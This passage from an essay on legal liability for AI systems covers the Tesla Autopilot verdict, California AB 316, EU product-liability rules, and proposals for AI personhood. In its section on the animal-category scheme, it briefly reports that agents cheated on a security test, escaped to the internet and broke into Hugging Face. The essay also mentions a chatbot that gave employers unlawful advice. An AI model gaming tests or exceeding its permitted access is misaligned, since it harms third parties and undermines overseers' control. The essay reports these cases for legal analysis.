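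The point about braking is sound because a remedy that causes other crashes may not be a safer design. The argument about attention is weaker because people predictably stop watching when a machine steers, and Tesla had encouraged them to. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional film in which viewers read that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". That weakens Tesla's claim that everyone knew the driver had to stay alert. McGee's recklessness still explains why the jury gave him the larger share of the fault.

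The punitive award depends on more than a defect. Tesla said it had shown no "reckless disregard for human life", which is close to denying moral blame. The business groups object that the award is almost five times the compensation Tesla owes. But it is about one and a half times the full $129 million in compensation, which includes McGee's share, so their objection depends largely on whether that share should be counted.

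Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. A Florida senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make such driving systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

### What legislatures have changed

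California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In a Californian court, the company could not argue that the file agent acted by itself, but it could argue that it had no way of knowing what the agent would do.

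This distinction closely follows the moral arguments, because indirect blame also depends on what people could have foreseen. A developer could still use Matthias's argument about prediction to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The statute mainly stops defendants from using the machine's autonomy itself as an excuse.

The European Union goes further in its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can then be liable for a defective program even if the developer was not careless. When judging whether a program is defective, a court considers the program's ability to keep learning after the sale, so the developer has to make that learning safe too. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,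 the court can presume that the program was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

The directive would do little for the office, however. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. A family whose photographs an agent destroys could have a claim, but a business client that loses its contracts or a professor who loses his lecture notes could not. Developers can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

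A second EU proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered people who use AI carelessly as well as those who make it. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A client who sues the company rather than the developer therefore still depends on his country's own rules about fault and proof.

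### Agents with too many owners, or none

Several lawyers think these rules leave gaps for AI agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers*, sees essential gaps in liability, above all for the companies that develop the underlying models. Such a gap could arise in the case of the client files. The client can sue the office because he has a contract with it. But he has no contract with the model's developer, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss to a stranger. The office could try to recover any damages it pays from its supplier, unless it accepted terms of service that rule this out.

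Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also discusses catastrophic risks and thinks the law needs to change to address them. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability for a disaster that costs a hundred times its value deters it no more than liability for one that only just bankrupts it. Compulsory insurance would help with mid-sized losses, but no insurer could cover the largest.

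*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals. The categories depend on how much risk a system poses and whether anyone can be held accountable for it. Pomeranians are low-risk systems with a clear owner, and pit bulls are riskier systems with an owner, such as software that ranks emergency patients. Foxes, which the law mostly tolerates, are open-source models that thousands of people copy and alter. Wolves are dangerous systems that no one controls.

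The scheme is easy to remember, but its examples are harder to classify than they seem. New York City's chatbot for businesses counts as a Pomeranian, a low-risk system, but it told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips and fire people for reporting sexual harassment. A worker who lost her job that way would not consider the risk low. Farrar's example of a wolf is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the agents were known to be OpenAI's, they seem more like escaped pit bulls, whose keepers have always been held responsible for them.

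Weinstock raises the harder problem that an agent may split a task among thousands of others, so that nobody can reconstruct who decided what. Employer's liability works better here than negligence does, because a client who can trace his loss to the company's system would not have to find the subagent that made the mistake, just as he does not have to find the clerk who lost his letter. It works less well when the subagents belong to other companies, each of which can blame the next.

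### Making the machine a legal person

If an agent has no owner, one could sue the agent itself. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, defend a limited version of this idea in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, and they think an AI could have the duty to pay damages without being conscious or having a vote. Companies are already legal persons, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has been one since 2017.

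Leibo and colleagues' main case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it does harm, and there is nobody to sue. Ships posed a similar problem because their owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law lets a claimant bring an action against the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They doubt that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would be enough, since sponsors can die or disappear.

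Unlike a ship, which is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time, an agent may have an empty account and a copy in another country. Leibo and colleagues propose registered capital or insurance, which would give the claimant something to collect. But the people most likely to release an ownerless agent are the least likely to register it. A fund would help with a useful agent whose sponsor has died. But the law could let a court freeze that fund and shut down the program without treating the agent as a person, so it is unclear what personhood adds.

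The more serious objection is that personhood would let people avoid responsibility for what their AI systems do. Leibo and colleagues take the idea of a fund from Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside money for a slave's business and limit his own liability to that amount. Suppose the file agent had a fund of $10,000 and destroyed records worth $200,000. The clients would be $190,000 short, and the company that chose to use the agent would owe them nothing more. Schneier argues that if companies could blame faulty AI for mistakes, they would have a reason to replace employees with software even where the software was worse.

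Defenders can reply that limited companies work this way too and most people accept them, but companies have directors. In a paper presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI legal person without an officeholder would lack what made the others governable, and if it had one, there would be little need to make it a legal person. Similarly, blaming Railway made sense largely because of the people in it.

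Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law can get the practical benefits of legal personhood for AI systems without granting them that status. They separate whether something is a legal person from whose conduct its acts count as. On their view, a court can treat what an AI did as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the developer, the deployer or the user. This works whenever such a party exists, but not for an orphaned agent, which has none and remains the best argument for Leibo and colleagues' proposal.

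Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects, and Utah followed in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to deny AI systems personhood, declare them non-sentient, and make their owners or users responsible for harm. The Ohio approach is more useful, at least on liability. Denying that the file agent is a person stops the company from shifting liability to it, but the client also needs to know who will pay. A legislature cannot settle by vote whether the agent is sentient, and compensation does not depend on the answer.

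### Where the law departs from the moral arguments

Negligence is the closest legal rule to the moral account of indirect blame, but the two differ in some cases. A manager who does her best but is less careful than a reasonable person would be can be liable, although she may deserve little blame. Courts accept this because they cannot see into her mind and because her clients need to be able to count on a common standard.

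Liability for defective products and for employees deliberately departs much further from moral blame. A developer that took every precaution may still have to pay, because it can spread the cost and is best placed to make the next version safer. Such a payment does not imply moral guilt. The injunction against Google also did not depend on fault, and it required only that whoever runs the system stop it from repeating a falsehood. Punitive damages are closer to moral blame, since juries award them for conduct that is worse than careless, though their size is partly meant to deter other companies.

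The law less reliably provides what Kiener calls strict answerability, the duty to give an account even without fault. A court can order the company to pay the client without making anyone explain why his file counted as old. Explanations tend to come out as a by-product of litigation. The jury in Miami saw internal evidence from Tesla because the case went to trial. If Tesla had settled, as McGee did, the families could have been paid without learning what the company knew about drivers who stop watching the road.
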